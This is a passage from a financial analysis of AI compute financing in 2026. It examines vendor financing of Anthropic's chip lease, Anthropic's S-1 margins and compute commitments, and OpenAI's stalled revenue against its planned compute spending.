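The rent will be large even for Anthropic. If this lease runs for five years, like those Epoch AI described, and the rent has to repay the full $63 billion at 7% interest, Anthropic will owe about $15.4 billion a year, excluding buildings and electricity. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, so the rent would take about 23% of annualized revenue.

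Broadcom gets a very large order and doesn't have to lend the money for it. In exchange, it has taken on the risk that Anthropic defaults. That is most likely to happen if demand for AI falls sharply, when the chips would lose value and Broadcom's other customers would cut their orders too. Custom chips may also be harder to lease to another company than Nvidia's, which more companies already know how to use.

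### Circular financing or ordinary vendor finance

Critics call arrangements like these circular financing, because suppliers help pay for their own sales. Suppose a chip maker lends an AI lab $10 billion, and the lab spends it all on chips that cost the maker $3 billion to produce. The maker reports $10 billion of revenue and $7 billion of profit, but it has $3 billion less cash than before the deal. The $10 billion it lent has come back as payment for the chips, and it now holds the lab's promise to repay the loan.

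If the lab earns enough from its customers, the maker eventually collects its $10 billion with interest, and the profit was real. If the lab fails and the chips are worthless, the maker has to write off the loan, which turns the $7 billion profit into a $3 billion loss. The maker's accounts for the year of the sale look the same either way. Investors who lent more because they took those sales as proof of demand would have been misled.

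CoreWeave was already facing accusations of circular financing and overreliance on Nvidia in December 2025 (Fortune, 2025). Its ties to suppliers now look likely to grow. Wheatley reports that chief executive Michael Intrator expects most of CoreWeave's capital in 2027 to come from customer prepayments and from hardware partners such as Nvidia, which sells CoreWeave its chips.

The usual reply is that suppliers in many industries finance their customers. Car makers lend to car buyers, and nobody doubts that demand for cars is real, because the buyers repay the loans from their wages. With this kind of vendor finance, the supplier waits to be paid. It becomes a problem when the borrower can repay only with more money from the supplier.

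So the best test is who pays in the end. For the computing Anthropic already uses, that test supports the reply. Dina reports that computing and infrastructure cost Anthropic $9.9 billion in the third quarter, against the $17 billion of revenue. Customers paid Anthropic considerably more than the computing cost, even if some are startups spending investors' money. But the Broadcom lease covers chips that arrive from 2027 on and is only one part of Anthropic's much larger commitments, and nobody can yet know whether revenue will grow enough to cover them.

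Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, said the transaction "validates that there is capital available to finance such growth". It does, but it is weak evidence of demand for Anthropic's models, because the first-lien lenders are relying on Broadcom's credit as well as Anthropic's. A similar loan at a similar rate without Broadcom's support would be much stronger evidence.

Trouble would probably appear in the suppliers' accounts before any default. If Broadcom's or Nvidia's guarantees, loans and investments in customers grow much faster than their sales, the sales increasingly depend on that support. Late payments or requests to renegotiate contracts would be another warning. The amount customers owed CoreWeave rose by $1.7 billion in the third quarter, while quarterly revenue rose by only $1.1 billion. One quarter proves little, and invoices for prepayments could explain the difference,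 but the gap would be worrying if it lasted.

For CoreWeave, the test depends on which customers are prepaying. Meta's money ultimately comes from advertisers, who have no stake in Nvidia's chip sales, while an AI lab's money may come from its own customers or from investors that include its suppliers. As Sean points out, the filing identifies large customers by letter rather than by name, so outsiders can't tell from it where 30% of CoreWeave's revenue comes from.

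## Anthropic: what fast growth did to its margin

The rent that SpaceX collects, and the rent that will repay the lenders who financed Broadcom's chips, must ultimately come from customers who pay to use Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic first published its accounts on October 26, 2026, when it filed to sell shares to the public. Its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) added third-quarter results a week later. In the second quarter, the company took in $2.08 for every dollar it spent on computing and made its first operating profit. In the third, revenue grew by another 47%, but that figure fell to $1.72 and the company made an operating loss again.

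### Revenue and computing cost since 2025

| $ billion | Revenue | Computing cost | Computing cost as a share of revenue | Operating result | Revenue per dollar of compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 4.59 | 7.3 | 159% | about −5.2 (projected) | $0.63 |
| First quarter 2026 | 4.73 | 3.39 | 72% | −1.67 | $1.40 |
| Second quarter 2026 | 11.56 | 5.56 | 48% | +0.97 | $2.08 |
| Third quarter 2026 | 16.96 | 9.86 | 58% | −0.57 | $1.72 |

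The revenue figures, the third-quarter computing cost and the last two ratios come from Sacra's *Anthropic*, a company profile that quotes the November amendment. Dividing second-quarter revenue by 2.08 gives that quarter's computing cost. Subtracting that cost from the half-year total of $8.945 billion gives the first-quarter cost. The half-year total comes from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), which took it from the first filing. The first-quarter loss is also calculated by subtraction, using results reported in Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026).

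The figures for 2025 are less reliable. TradeIdea's *The Compute Trap Behind AI Growth* (2026) puts the computing cost at $7.3 billion, which is consistent with the $4.4 billion Sacra gives for the first nine months. The operating result is a company projection from December 2025, cited by Epoch AI, and excludes depreciation.

Even after the third-quarter drop, Anthropic earns far more per dollar of compute than it did in 2025. Lorica (2026) calculates in *Anthropic's IPO* that it earned about 40 cents per dollar in early 2025. The figures above imply that this rose to about 70 cents in the last quarter of that year and then tripled over the next six months.

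The slowdown is clearer in the quarter-to-quarter changes than in the averages. Between the first and second quarters, Anthropic's revenue rose by $6.8 billion and its computing costs by $2.2 billion, or about $3.15 of new revenue for each additional dollar spent on compute. Between the second and third, revenue rose by $5.4 billion and computing costs by $4.3 billion, or about $1.25 of new revenue per additional dollar.

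How high the ratio has to be for a profit depends on the company's other costs:

**Operating margin = 1 − (1 ÷ revenue per dollar of compute) − other costs as a share of revenue**

In the third quarter, compute costs were 58% of revenue and all other costs were 45%, so Anthropic's margin was −3%. With other costs at that level, Anthropic needed $1.82 of revenue per dollar of compute to break even. But those other costs included $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a program that matches employees' donations to charity. Without those charges, it would have needed only $1.50.

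### Why each dollar of compute brought in less

Anthropic attributes the third-quarter loss mainly to the donation charges and to $5.0 billion of computing bought under short-term commitments. It says this computing "currently costs significantly more" than similar capacity under its multi-year contracts. The donation charges aren't computing costs, so they don't affect revenue per dollar of compute.

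Short-term capacity made up half of the quarter's computing bill. It also accounted for nearly all of the bill's growth, because the other half, $4.9 billion, was less than the entire second-quarter bill. Dina reports that TechCrunch linked the weaker margin to deals with smaller cloud providers such as Nscale. Anthropic's payments to SpaceX look like a better explanation, because they apparently totaled about $5.03 billion in the same quarter.

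Anthropic hasn't published the size of the premium. If short-term capacity hypothetically cost 50% more than the same capacity under a multi-year contract, the capacity that cost $5.0 billion would have cost $3.3 billion at the lower price. The total bill would then have been $8.2 billion, or 48.3% of revenue. The actual share in the second quarter was 48.1%, so a 50% premium would explain nearly the whole rise.

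| Assumed premium on short-term capacity | Third-quarter bill at multi-year prices | Share of revenue | Revenue per dollar of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $9.9 billion | 58% | $1.72 |
| 25% | $8.9 billion | 52% | $1.91 |
| 50% | $8.2 billion | 48% | $2.07 |
| 100% | $7.4 billion | 43% | $2.30 |

A premium of 50% is plausible. SpaceX's original lease cost Anthropic $25–30 million per megawatt per year, while CoreWeave was signing new four- or five-year contracts at $20–25 million, which suggests a premium between zero and 50%. But much of Anthropic's long-term capacity probably dates from before rents rose in 2026, and CoreWeave's average across its fleet, including older contracts, was only $9 million. Compared with contracts like those, the premium could be well over 100%. The table also makes the explanation look slightly stronger than it is, because the second quarter already included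 some short-term capacity from SpaceX.

Lower prices also reduced the margin. Anthropic estimates that cheaper new model versions and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Adding that back would raise the ratio from $1.72 to $1.78 and lower the cost share by two percentage points. A premium of about 40% would then be enough to explain the remainder. This adjustment probably overstates the effect of the price cuts, since some customers used Claude more because it was cheaper.

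### What the combined ratio hides

Revenue per dollar of compute counts the cost of training as well as serving customers, but the first filing makes it possible to roughly separate the two for the first half of 2026. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that serving customers cost Anthropic $2.4 billion, while revenue was $16.3 billion. That is a gross margin of 85%, or $6.80 of revenue for every dollar of serving cost.

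The total computing bill for those six months was $8.9 billion, so at least $6.5 billion went to something other than serving paying customers. Most of that presumably went to training and research experiments, though some may have gone to serving free users and to the company's own use of Claude. Kahn puts research computing at $9.7 billion, which is more than the entire computing bill, so that figure probably includes researchers' pay.

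Inference therefore took about 27% of the computing bill. In 2025 the split was more even, with $4.1 billion for training and $2.7 billion for inference, according to reports that Epoch AI cites. Anthropic's ratio improved in 2026 even though a larger share of its computing spending produced no direct revenue.

Anthropic's cost of serving its models rose 135% between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, while its revenue rose 1,300%. Its gross margin therefore went from about 12% to 85%, and each extra dollar of revenue cost about nine cents to serve. According to 许 in *SemiAnalysis解读Anthropic招股书*, analysts at SemiAnalysis reached similar figures and estimated that a megawatt of inference capacity now brings Anthropic more than $60 million a year, up from about $16 million in 2025.

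At a gross margin of 85%, that megawatt costs about $9 million a year, the same as CoreWeave's fleet average. At SpaceX's original rent, it would cost $25–30 million, and the gross margin would be 50% to 58%. So it makes sense for Anthropic to rent expensive chips when customers are waiting to use them, but it couldn't run the whole business that way. Training and the other uses took 40% of revenue in the first half. If all its serving capacity cost as much as SpaceX's, computing would take 82% to 90% of revenue, not including salaries.

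The third-quarter drop is harder to interpret without this split. Take a hypothetical company with revenue of 100 that spends 15 on serving and 33 on training, which gives a ratio of about 2.08. The ratio falls to 1.72 if either serving costs rise to 25 or training costs rise to 43, with the other cost unchanged. In the first case the company earns less on each customer, while in the second it may be preparing a model that brings in much more revenue the following year. A company could also raise its ratio for a few months by cutting back on training, but this could reduce its later revenue.

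If Anthropic stopped training new models, it would probably lose revenue quite soon. *Anthropic’s S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026) reports that more than 80% of the company's revenue comes from models at most six months old. That supports counting training as a running cost, and it means the 85% margin leaves out most of what Anthropic spends to keep its customers.

The ratio also leaves out the cost of reaching customers. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026), in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, point out that more than 40% of Anthropic's revenue comes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and that Anthropic doesn't disclose what it pays each of them. These companies also sell computing power to Anthropic. Sales, marketing and partnerships cost $3.17 billion in the first half, more than serving the models did.

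### Why the net loss was forty times the operating loss

Anthropic's net loss for the third quarter was $23.3 billion, compared with an operating loss of $567 million. Most of the difference is an accounting charge on convertible notes, which are loans the lender can exchange for shares.

Convertible notes can increase a company's reported loss as its value rises. Suppose an investor lends a company $10 billion through notes that convert into a tenth of its shares, and the company's value then rises from $100 billion to $150 billion. The investor's tenth is now worth $15 billion, so the company records a debt of $15 billion and an expense of $5 billion, though it has paid out no cash.

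Charges of this kind on notes and similar instruments came to $21.9 billion in the third quarter. For the first nine months of 2026, they made up $94.3 billion of the $104.0 billion net loss, while the operating loss was $1.26 billion. Anthropic's net loss for 2025 was $42.0 billion, according to IANS's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue* (2026). That was nine times its revenue that year.

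The charges reflect a loss to the other shareholders, who own less of the company once the notes convert. But they use no cash and don't show whether customers cover the cost of computing. The operating result is a better guide to that, though it also includes large non-cash items. Excluding stock-based pay and the donation charges, Anthropic's operating profit was $2.46 billion in the third quarter, a margin of 15%, down from 19% in the second. The adjusted figure overstates profitability because stock-based pay is a real cost of employing people, but the drop of four percentage points is a fair measure of how much short-term computing hurt the business.

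### Positive cash flow and little capital expenditure

Anthropic's operating cash flow was $6.6 billion for the first nine months of 2026, up from −$2 billion a year earlier. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports $3.93 billion for the first half, which leaves about $2.7 billion for the third quarter. Anthropic attributes part of the first-half improvement to some customers who paid early and some suppliers it had not yet paid. Interest on its large cash balance probably helped too.

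*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that Anthropic has spent very little money, since it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. That is correct about the past, but because Anthropic rents its chips, its past cash flow leaves out most of the cost of expansion that a cloud operator's accounts would include.

The hypothetical asset from the first section cost 100 and earned 40 a year after running costs. A company that buys it has a free cash flow of −60 in the first year. A second company serves the same customers but rents the same asset for five years at 30 a year. It has no capital expenditure, and its free cash flow in the first year is +10. It still owes 120 in future rent, which appears in neither its operating cash flow nor its capital expenditure for that year.

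Anthropic's positive cash flow can't be compared directly with CoreWeave's −$7.5 billion in the third quarter, because CoreWeave and SpaceX spend the money up front and Anthropic pays them back over time. Anthropic's closest equivalent to a capex budget is the payments it has committed to make.

Future leases could make free cash flow even less informative. Under US accounting rules, if a lease resembles a purchase on credit, the tenant reports most of the rent as repayment of debt. Those payments count as financing, so they don't reduce operating cash flow, or free cash flow as most companies define it. Anyone following Anthropic's accounts after 2026 should probably subtract them from free cash flow.

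### Commitments of $895 billion

In the November 2 amendment, Anthropic disclosed $895.4 billion of purchase and lease commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. About $447.5 billion of that falls before the end of 2030, and almost all the rest between 2031 and 2045. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that another amendment eight days later raised the total by $5.5 billion.

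The $447.5 billion comes to about $105 billion a year if spread evenly from October 2026 to December 2030. Anthropic's computing bill in the third quarter was equivalent to $39 billion a year. If computing keeps taking 58% of revenue, Anthropic would need yearly revenue of about $180 billion to cover a $105 billion bill. At the second quarter's 48%, it would need about $220 billion. Its third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $68 billion a year, and Sacra estimates that the annual rate had reached $80 billion by the end of October.

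At 58%, Anthropic would spend more of each revenue dollar on computing and have less left for everything else. The corresponding revenue figure, $180 billion, is therefore closer to what it needs to get by, while $220 billion is closer to what it needs for a comfortable profit.

The amount Anthropic actually has to pay could be very different from the $895.4 billion in commitments it disclosed. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026), about $213.8 billion of that total is under arrangements that Anthropic can terminate or that start only under certain conditions. The SpaceX agreements, worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029, probably account for more than half of this. The total also excludes another $150–175 billion that Anthropic expects to pay under arrangements with no fixed dollar amount.

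The table shows how much these two items could change the answer. It assumes that the full amount of each falls before 2031, which exaggerates both effects.

| Payments through 2030 | Per year | Revenue needed at a 58% share | Revenue needed at a 48% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| $447.5 billion, as disclosed | $105 billion | $180 billion | $220 billion |
| Without the arrangements that could end or never start | $55 billion | $95 billion | $115 billion |
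| With another $175 billion of payments | $146 billion | $250 billion | $305 billion |

The calculation has other weaknesses. Anthropic will surely sign more contracts before 2030, so its computing bill will be larger than what it has already promised to pay. The share of revenue that goes to computing also changes. It fell from 159% to 48% in little more than a year, then rose again. The payments won't be equal from year to year either.

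Anthropic owes $69.8 billion in the 12 months after September 30, 2026. To keep that at 58% of revenue, it would need $120 billion in revenue over the same period, which means growing about 24% per quarter from its third-quarter level. Bringing the share down to 48% would take $145 billion, or about 33% growth per quarter.

Sacra estimates that Anthropic's annualized revenue rose 23% in three months, from $65 billion in July to $80 billion in October. If revenue kept growing at that rate, Anthropic would take in about $120 billion over the 12 months, and the promised payments would equal 58% of it. On this estimate, that growth would stop computing from taking a larger share of revenue, but it wouldn't restore the second quarter's margin. Any capacity Anthropic buys beyond its existing commitments would raise computing's share.

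### The money available to pay for it

Anthropic had $146.6 billion of liquidity at the end of September, made up of $95.6 billion in cash, $36.3 billion in short-term investments and $14.8 billion it could still borrow. That covers two years of payments at the first year's level, or about 17 months at $105 billion a year, before counting any revenue.

Anthropic (2026) announced on November 20 that it had closed its public offering at $83 a share. The company received about $91.6 billion from the offering and sold another $26.0 billion of shares in a private placement, according to overfeed.news' *Anthropic announces closing of initial public offering* (2026). Before fees, the two sales increased its liquidity by 80%, to about $264 billion.

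The private placement consisted of Class N shares, most of which are held by strategic business partners. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have previously invested in Anthropic while selling it computing, so some of the $26 billion may come from suppliers and go back to them as payment for computing. The public offering is harder to call circular, since outside investors could see the commitments before they bought.

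### Replacing short-term capacity with Anthropic Direct

Anthropic plans to lower its computing costs through a program called Anthropic Direct, which will give it data centers dedicated to its own use. According to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026), partners find the land, secure the power, provide the buildings and manage the sites. Anthropic leases the computing capacity from them instead of buying a cloud company's finished service. It began signing the contracts around the end of September 2026 and expects Direct to supply a growing share of its computing.

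Leasing this way should remove part of the cloud operator's profit from the price. It also makes Anthropic less dependent on Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which compete with it and may want the same chips for their own models. Anthropic has asked cloud providers for more capacity than they were willing to supply, so this independence may matter as much as the lower price.

If the premium on short-term capacity really is 50%, buying the third quarter's $5.0 billion of short-term capacity at long-term prices would have saved $1.7 billion and raised the adjusted operating margin from 15% to 24%. That saving will take time, because deliveries under the Broadcom lease start only in 2027 and each site also needs a finished building and a power connection.

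Anthropic's short-term computing bill is about to grow. The company expects to pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month from December, or $9.3 billion a quarter. If its other computing costs stayed at the third quarter's $4.9 billion, the total would be $14.2 billion a quarter. Anthropic would then need quarterly revenue of $24 billion to keep computing costs at 58% of revenue, and about $30 billion to bring them down to 48%. In October, its revenue was running at $20 billion a quarter.

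Direct also replaces a flexible cost with a fixed one. Franzen reports that a single equipment lease commits Anthropic to about $125.2 billion of rent over five years, excluding interest. That is about $25 billion a year, more than Anthropic spent on all its computing in the first nine months of 2026. Anthropic can leave the SpaceX agreements on 90 days' notice from early 2027, but under a five-year lease it must keep paying for chips it may no longer want.

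The premium on short-term capacity is therefore partly the price of being able to leave. Suppose some capacity costs 100 a year on a five-year lease and 150 a year on short notice. The lease costs 500 in total, even if Anthropic stops needing the capacity, and short-term rent reaches that total after three years and four months. If Anthropic is confident it will need the capacity for longer than that, the lease is cheaper, unless short-term rents fall in the meantime. If demand disappeared after two years, renting on short notice would save it 200.

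### A temporary squeeze or a lasting mismatch

The favorable reading is that Anthropic had more customers than it planned for and paid extra to serve them. According to Dina, TechCrunch called the lower margin more likely a blip than a lasting problem. The short-term bill was large enough that a modest premium on it accounts for the entire drop in margin, which supports this reading. Existing customers' spending also supports it, since they spent about nine times as much in the third quarter as a year earlier.

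SemiAnalysis also argued that the commitments are cheap for the capacity they buy. At about $100 billion per gigawatt, the price in a recent agreement with Nscale, $500 billion would pay for five gigawatts, and Anthropic had contracted for clearly more than that. If that is right, Anthropic's average cost per chip should fall as the long-term capacity arrives, provided it has work for the chips.

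The unfavorable reading starts with Anthropic's customer contracts. *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that usage-based sales brought in 79% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and that Anthropic acknowledges "much of it is not subject to long-term contractual commitments". Customers can often reduce their usage or leave with little or no notice. But some of Anthropic's own contracts are take-or-pay, and missing certain payments could put it in default on other agreements.

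At the end of September, Anthropic's signed customer contracts covered $13.8 billion of future revenue, up $3.0 billion in three months as it offered discounts to customers who would commit to minimum spending. The $13.8 billion is less than three months of sales and a fifth of what Anthropic owes its suppliers over the following year. Its total commitments to suppliers are 65 times as large as its customer contracts.

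Revenue is also concentrated for a company with so many customers. The five largest customers accounted for about a quarter of it in the first nine months. If four-fifths of revenue depends on models released in the last six months, a competitor with a better model could take much of it within a year. Sacra cites the legal software company Spellbook, which moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic began competing with it.

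*Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026) treats third-quarter growth as the main open question, since the slowdown could be a pause or a sign that demand is nearing saturation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that the company has to order capacity years before it knows how much revenue that capacity will bring, so it plans around a low-growth scenario near the 10th percentile of its expectations.

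A rough calculation suggests that Anthropic could survive for several years without revenue growth. Suppose revenue stays at October's rate of $80 billion a year, compute costs $105 billion a year, and other cash costs stay at the third-quarter rate of about $18.5 billion a year. Anthropic would lose about $44 billion a year, or $186 billion by the end of 2030. It had about $250 billion after the listing, excluding its credit line, so it could meet every disclosed payment and have about $60 billion left. With the same costs, revenue of $65 billion a year would be just enough for its cash to last through 2030.

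A default before 2031 therefore looks unlikely unless revenue falls below its third-quarter level or the payments without fixed amounts turn out to be large and due early. But in this scenario shareholders would be paying for more than a third of the computing, and the company would enter 2031 with another $448 billion of commitments and little money to meet them. It would also have trained its models on a budget set for a much larger business, and might be able to cut that budget only by idling chips it was still paying for.

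The favorable reading seems more likely for the third quarter, because the extra cost of short-term capacity is large enough to explain the lower margin and Anthropic can stop paying it. The reading is much weaker as a forecast, because even if Direct lowers the cost per chip, Anthropic's revenue must still more than double by the end of the decade to cover the chips.

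## OpenAI: commitments made ahead of revenue

OpenAI plans to spend on a similar scale to Anthropic but has less revenue to pay for it. In the third quarter of 2026 it took in $10 billion and made an operating loss of $13.5 billion. At the end of November its annualized revenue was about $50 billion, the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below plan. OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026 and forecasts that it will spend about $750 billion on computing through 2030.

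### Where the figures come from

OpenAI is a private company, so most of these numbers became public through its investors or leaks. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, relays a Wall Street Journal report on the stalled growth that relies on anonymous sources. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) cites people familiar with the company's finances. The third-quarter revenue figure is more reliable because, according to Dina (2026) in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, OpenAI gave it to investors on November 10.

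| Figure | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Third-quarter revenue of $10 billion | OpenAI, to investors |
| Adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion | Documents seen by the Wall Street Journal |
| Operating loss of $13.5 billion, including stock-based pay | Financial Times report |
| Annualized revenue of $50 billion at the end of September | OpenAI, to investors |
| The same at the end of November, about 20% below plan | Unnamed sources |
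| Cash use of $45 billion in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027 | Unnamed sources |
| Revenue of $35 billion in 2026 and $105 billion in 2027 | OpenAI, to investors, according to press reports |
| Computing costs of $750 billion through 2030 | Press reports of OpenAI's forecast |

The two operating loss figures are consistent because the $10.9 billion excludes $2.6 billion of stock-based pay, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). With that pay included, OpenAI spent $2.35 for every dollar of revenue. The adjusted loss fell from 150% of revenue in the second quarter to 109% in the third, but only because revenue grew by almost half. In dollars, the adjusted loss grew by about $0.8 billion, since adjusted costs rose by $4.1 billion and revenue by $3.3 billion.

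### What annualized revenue measures

According to *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026), OpenAI takes what its current subscribers pay and adds an estimate of a full year's usage-based sales, extrapolated from recent activity. OpenAI declined to explain its method to Fortune.

The projected part of annualized revenue can change a lot on little evidence. Suppose a company has subscriptions worth $24 billion a year, and its other customers spend $500 million in a normal week. That weekly spending comes to $26 billion over a year, so annualized revenue is $50 billion. If a new model raises spending to $700 million for one week, annualized revenue jumps to about $60 billion. If spending then returns to normal, the company has earned only an extra $200 million.

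OpenAI's figure of $50 billion a year seems more solid than that. 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 今年现金消耗预计达 450 亿美元*, reports that the company expects almost $13 billion in revenue in the fourth quarter, slightly above the $12.5 billion a quarter that a steady $50 billion a year implies.

In September, OpenAI's annualized revenue was widely reported as $70 billion, which was $20 billion too high by the company's own accounting (Mills, 2026, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*). The higher figure was an attempt to restate OpenAI's revenue by Anthropic's method, so that investors could compare the two companies. If a customer pays $100 for a model through a cloud provider, Anthropic records $100 of revenue and lists the provider's cut as an expense, while OpenAI records only its own share of some partner sales.

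By that method, OpenAI was about level with Anthropic at the end of September, so comparing its quarterly revenue of $10 billion with Anthropic's $17 billion makes OpenAI look smaller than it is. But the extra $20 billion would go to partners, so it couldn't pay for computing.

### How much of the $750 billion OpenAI has signed for

Hess (2026), in *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*, describes the $750 billion as projected spending, though news reports often call it a commitment. OpenAI could still cut the portion for which it hasn't signed contracts.

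OpenAI has signed large contracts, though. 鲍 and 张, in *OpenAI预计2030年算力支出7500亿美元！公司仍直呼“算力非常不足*, list $250 billion of additional spending on Microsoft's cloud and $138 billion over eight years on Amazon's. 虎嗅网's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026) puts a contract with Oracle at about $300 billion. Together these total about $688 billion. Some of that spending falls after 2030, and OpenAI hasn't published a schedule for the Microsoft portion, so it is unclear how much of the $750 billion OpenAI is contractually bound to spend.

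More contracts have followed. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Will Back First Phase of OpenAI Project* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had agreed to take up to about 8 gigawatts at a site in Ohio, with the first 800 megawatts due by 2028. Nvidia is backing the first phase with as much as $105 billion.

Spread over the five years from 2026, $750 billion is $150 billion a year, three times OpenAI's current annualized revenue. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, reports a higher figure from a presentation that OpenAI prepared in July for a computing deal. The presentation forecast $856 billion in spending on computing and infrastructure, with free cash flow of −$278 billion, over the same five years. The $856 billion may cover more kinds of spending than the $750 billion does.

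李 adds that the presentation forecast total revenue of $840 billion for those years. OpenAI was therefore planning for an average of about 98 cents of revenue per dollar spent on compute and infrastructure over five years, while Anthropic earned $1.72 in revenue per dollar spent on compute in the third quarter. The comparison is somewhat unfair to OpenAI, because infrastructure it pays for in 2029 or 2030 will keep working afterwards. Even so, the plan depended on outside money throughout.

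Parekh (2026), in *Anthropic’s $517B vs OpenAI’s $750B Compute Race*, reports that OpenAI aims to have 30 gigawatts of computing capacity by 2030. That would cost about $1.2 trillion to build at $41 billion per gigawatt. If OpenAI pays $750 billion by 2030, the partners that built the capacity will still need years of rent after that to recover their outlay.

### When the computing bill grows and revenue doesn't

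A hypothetical company has revenue of 100. It pays 60 for computing under long contracts, and its other costs are 30% of revenue, which leaves a margin of 10%. It expects revenue to grow by half next year, so it has signed contracts that raise its computing bill by half, to 90.

| Revenue growth | Revenue | Computing | Other costs | Profit | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 150 | 90 | 45 | 15 | 10% |
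| 20% | 120 | 90 | 36 | −6 | −5% |
| 0% | 100 | 90 | 30 | −20 | −20% |

Revenue growth of 20%, which would be strong for most companies, causes a loss here. The company has to pay for the compute it expected to need when it signed, often two or three years earlier, even if current demand brings in less revenue than it expected.

If the contracts raise the bill a further 50% in the second year, to 135, and revenue stays at 100, the margin falls to −65%. The company would need revenue of 225, or 125% growth in a single year, to get back to 10%.

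The company could rent out the compute it doesn't need. After a year of no growth, it needs only 60 of the 90 it pays for. If it rents out the other 30 at full price, its margin returns to 10%. At half price, the margin is −5%. This works best during a shortage, when other companies are looking for chips. It works badly if demand is weak everywhere, and in early December The Information reported unsold servers and falling rental rates for Nvidia's chips.

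OpenAI started from a loss rather than a 10% margin, so its revenue must grow faster than its bill just to catch up. Its 2027 forecast assumes it will. If revenue is $13 billion in the fourth quarter of 2026, it must grow about 30% in each quarter of 2027 to reach $105 billion for the year. Revenue grew 18% in the second quarter of 2026 and almost 50% in the third, but has barely grown since.

### The price competition of autumn 2026

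The release dates of a few models contributed heavily to OpenAI's strong third quarter and weak fourth quarter. By 虎嗅网's account, GPT-6 Astra came out in September and tied with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in tests by the firm Artificial Analysis, at 40% of the cost per task. Nineteen days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, which matched Fable 5.1 on most work at 40% of its price. On October 13, Google released Gemini 4 Argon at a fifth of GPT-6 Astra's price per token.

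OpenAI had also cut its prices, which helped at first. 金融界 cites outside data suggesting that some businesses came to OpenAI because they wanted something cheaper than Claude. By the time OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, those customers had several cheap and capable models to choose from, and early testers disliked Astra. Forlini quotes a developer who "genuinely hated" parts of it but praised its ability to operate a computer.

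Spending on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can switch between companies' models, shows how quickly customers can move. About two weeks after release, GPT-6 Astra accounted for 23.9% of estimated spending there, compared with 5.9% for GPT-6.2 Astra at the same point. Opus 5.5 reached 33.4% in its fourth week. This data probably overstates how quickly customers switch overall, because OpenRouter attracts the developers who find switching easiest and doesn't count ChatGPT subscriptions or large companies' direct contracts.

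Losing customers to a better model is so damaging because the rent on the chips stays the same. Suppose a company rents capacity for 100 a month, fills it, and sells the output for 200. A rival then offers an equally good model at 40% of the price. If the company matches that price and keeps every customer, it takes in 80 and loses 20 a month. It can't recover the loss by selling more tokens, because its chips are already fully used. If it keeps its old price and three-quarters of its customers leave, it takes in 50 and loses 50 a month, with most of its chips idle.

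Two things make this less severe in practice. The rival needs chips for the customers it wins, which could create demand for the spare ones, and in the third quarter Anthropic was already paying extra for short-term capacity. A company can also use its spare chips for research. According to 虎嗅网, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI agents a day in October at public prices, 62% more than in September. That research may well produce a better model sooner, but it brings in no immediate revenue to pay the rent on the chips.

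Customers can leave or return within a month, so OpenAI's next good release might end both its two flat months and Anthropic's lead. Demand that shifts this quickly is a poor basis for contracts that last five years or more.

### Payback on a model

AI models and the chips that run them have separate payback periods. A chip no longer needed for one task can be used for another, and it may earn money for six years or longer. Any development cost a model has not recovered by the time customers prefer a newer one is lost, and GPT-6 Astra was OpenAI's best model for about two months.

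Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued in a 2025 interview that each model can make money while its developer loses more every year. In his simplified example, a company spends $100 million in 2023 on a model that earns $200 million in 2024, but each new model costs ten times as much as the last.

| $ billion | Revenue from last year's model | Cost of training the next one | Company's result |
|---|---|---|---|
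| 2023 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| 2024 | 0.2 | 1 | −0.8 |
| 2025 | 2 | 10 | −8 |

The first two models each earn twice what they cost, yet the company's losses grow eightfold or more each year. If it stopped increasing its spending, it would soon show a profit. On this view, a large loss reflects a large investment in the next model, and investors should look at the returns on earlier models.

The example sets aside the cost of serving customers, which makes a big difference:

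**Share of development cost recovered = (revenue from the model ÷ development cost) × gross margin**

A model that earns twice its development cost recovers all of it only if its gross margin is at least 50%.

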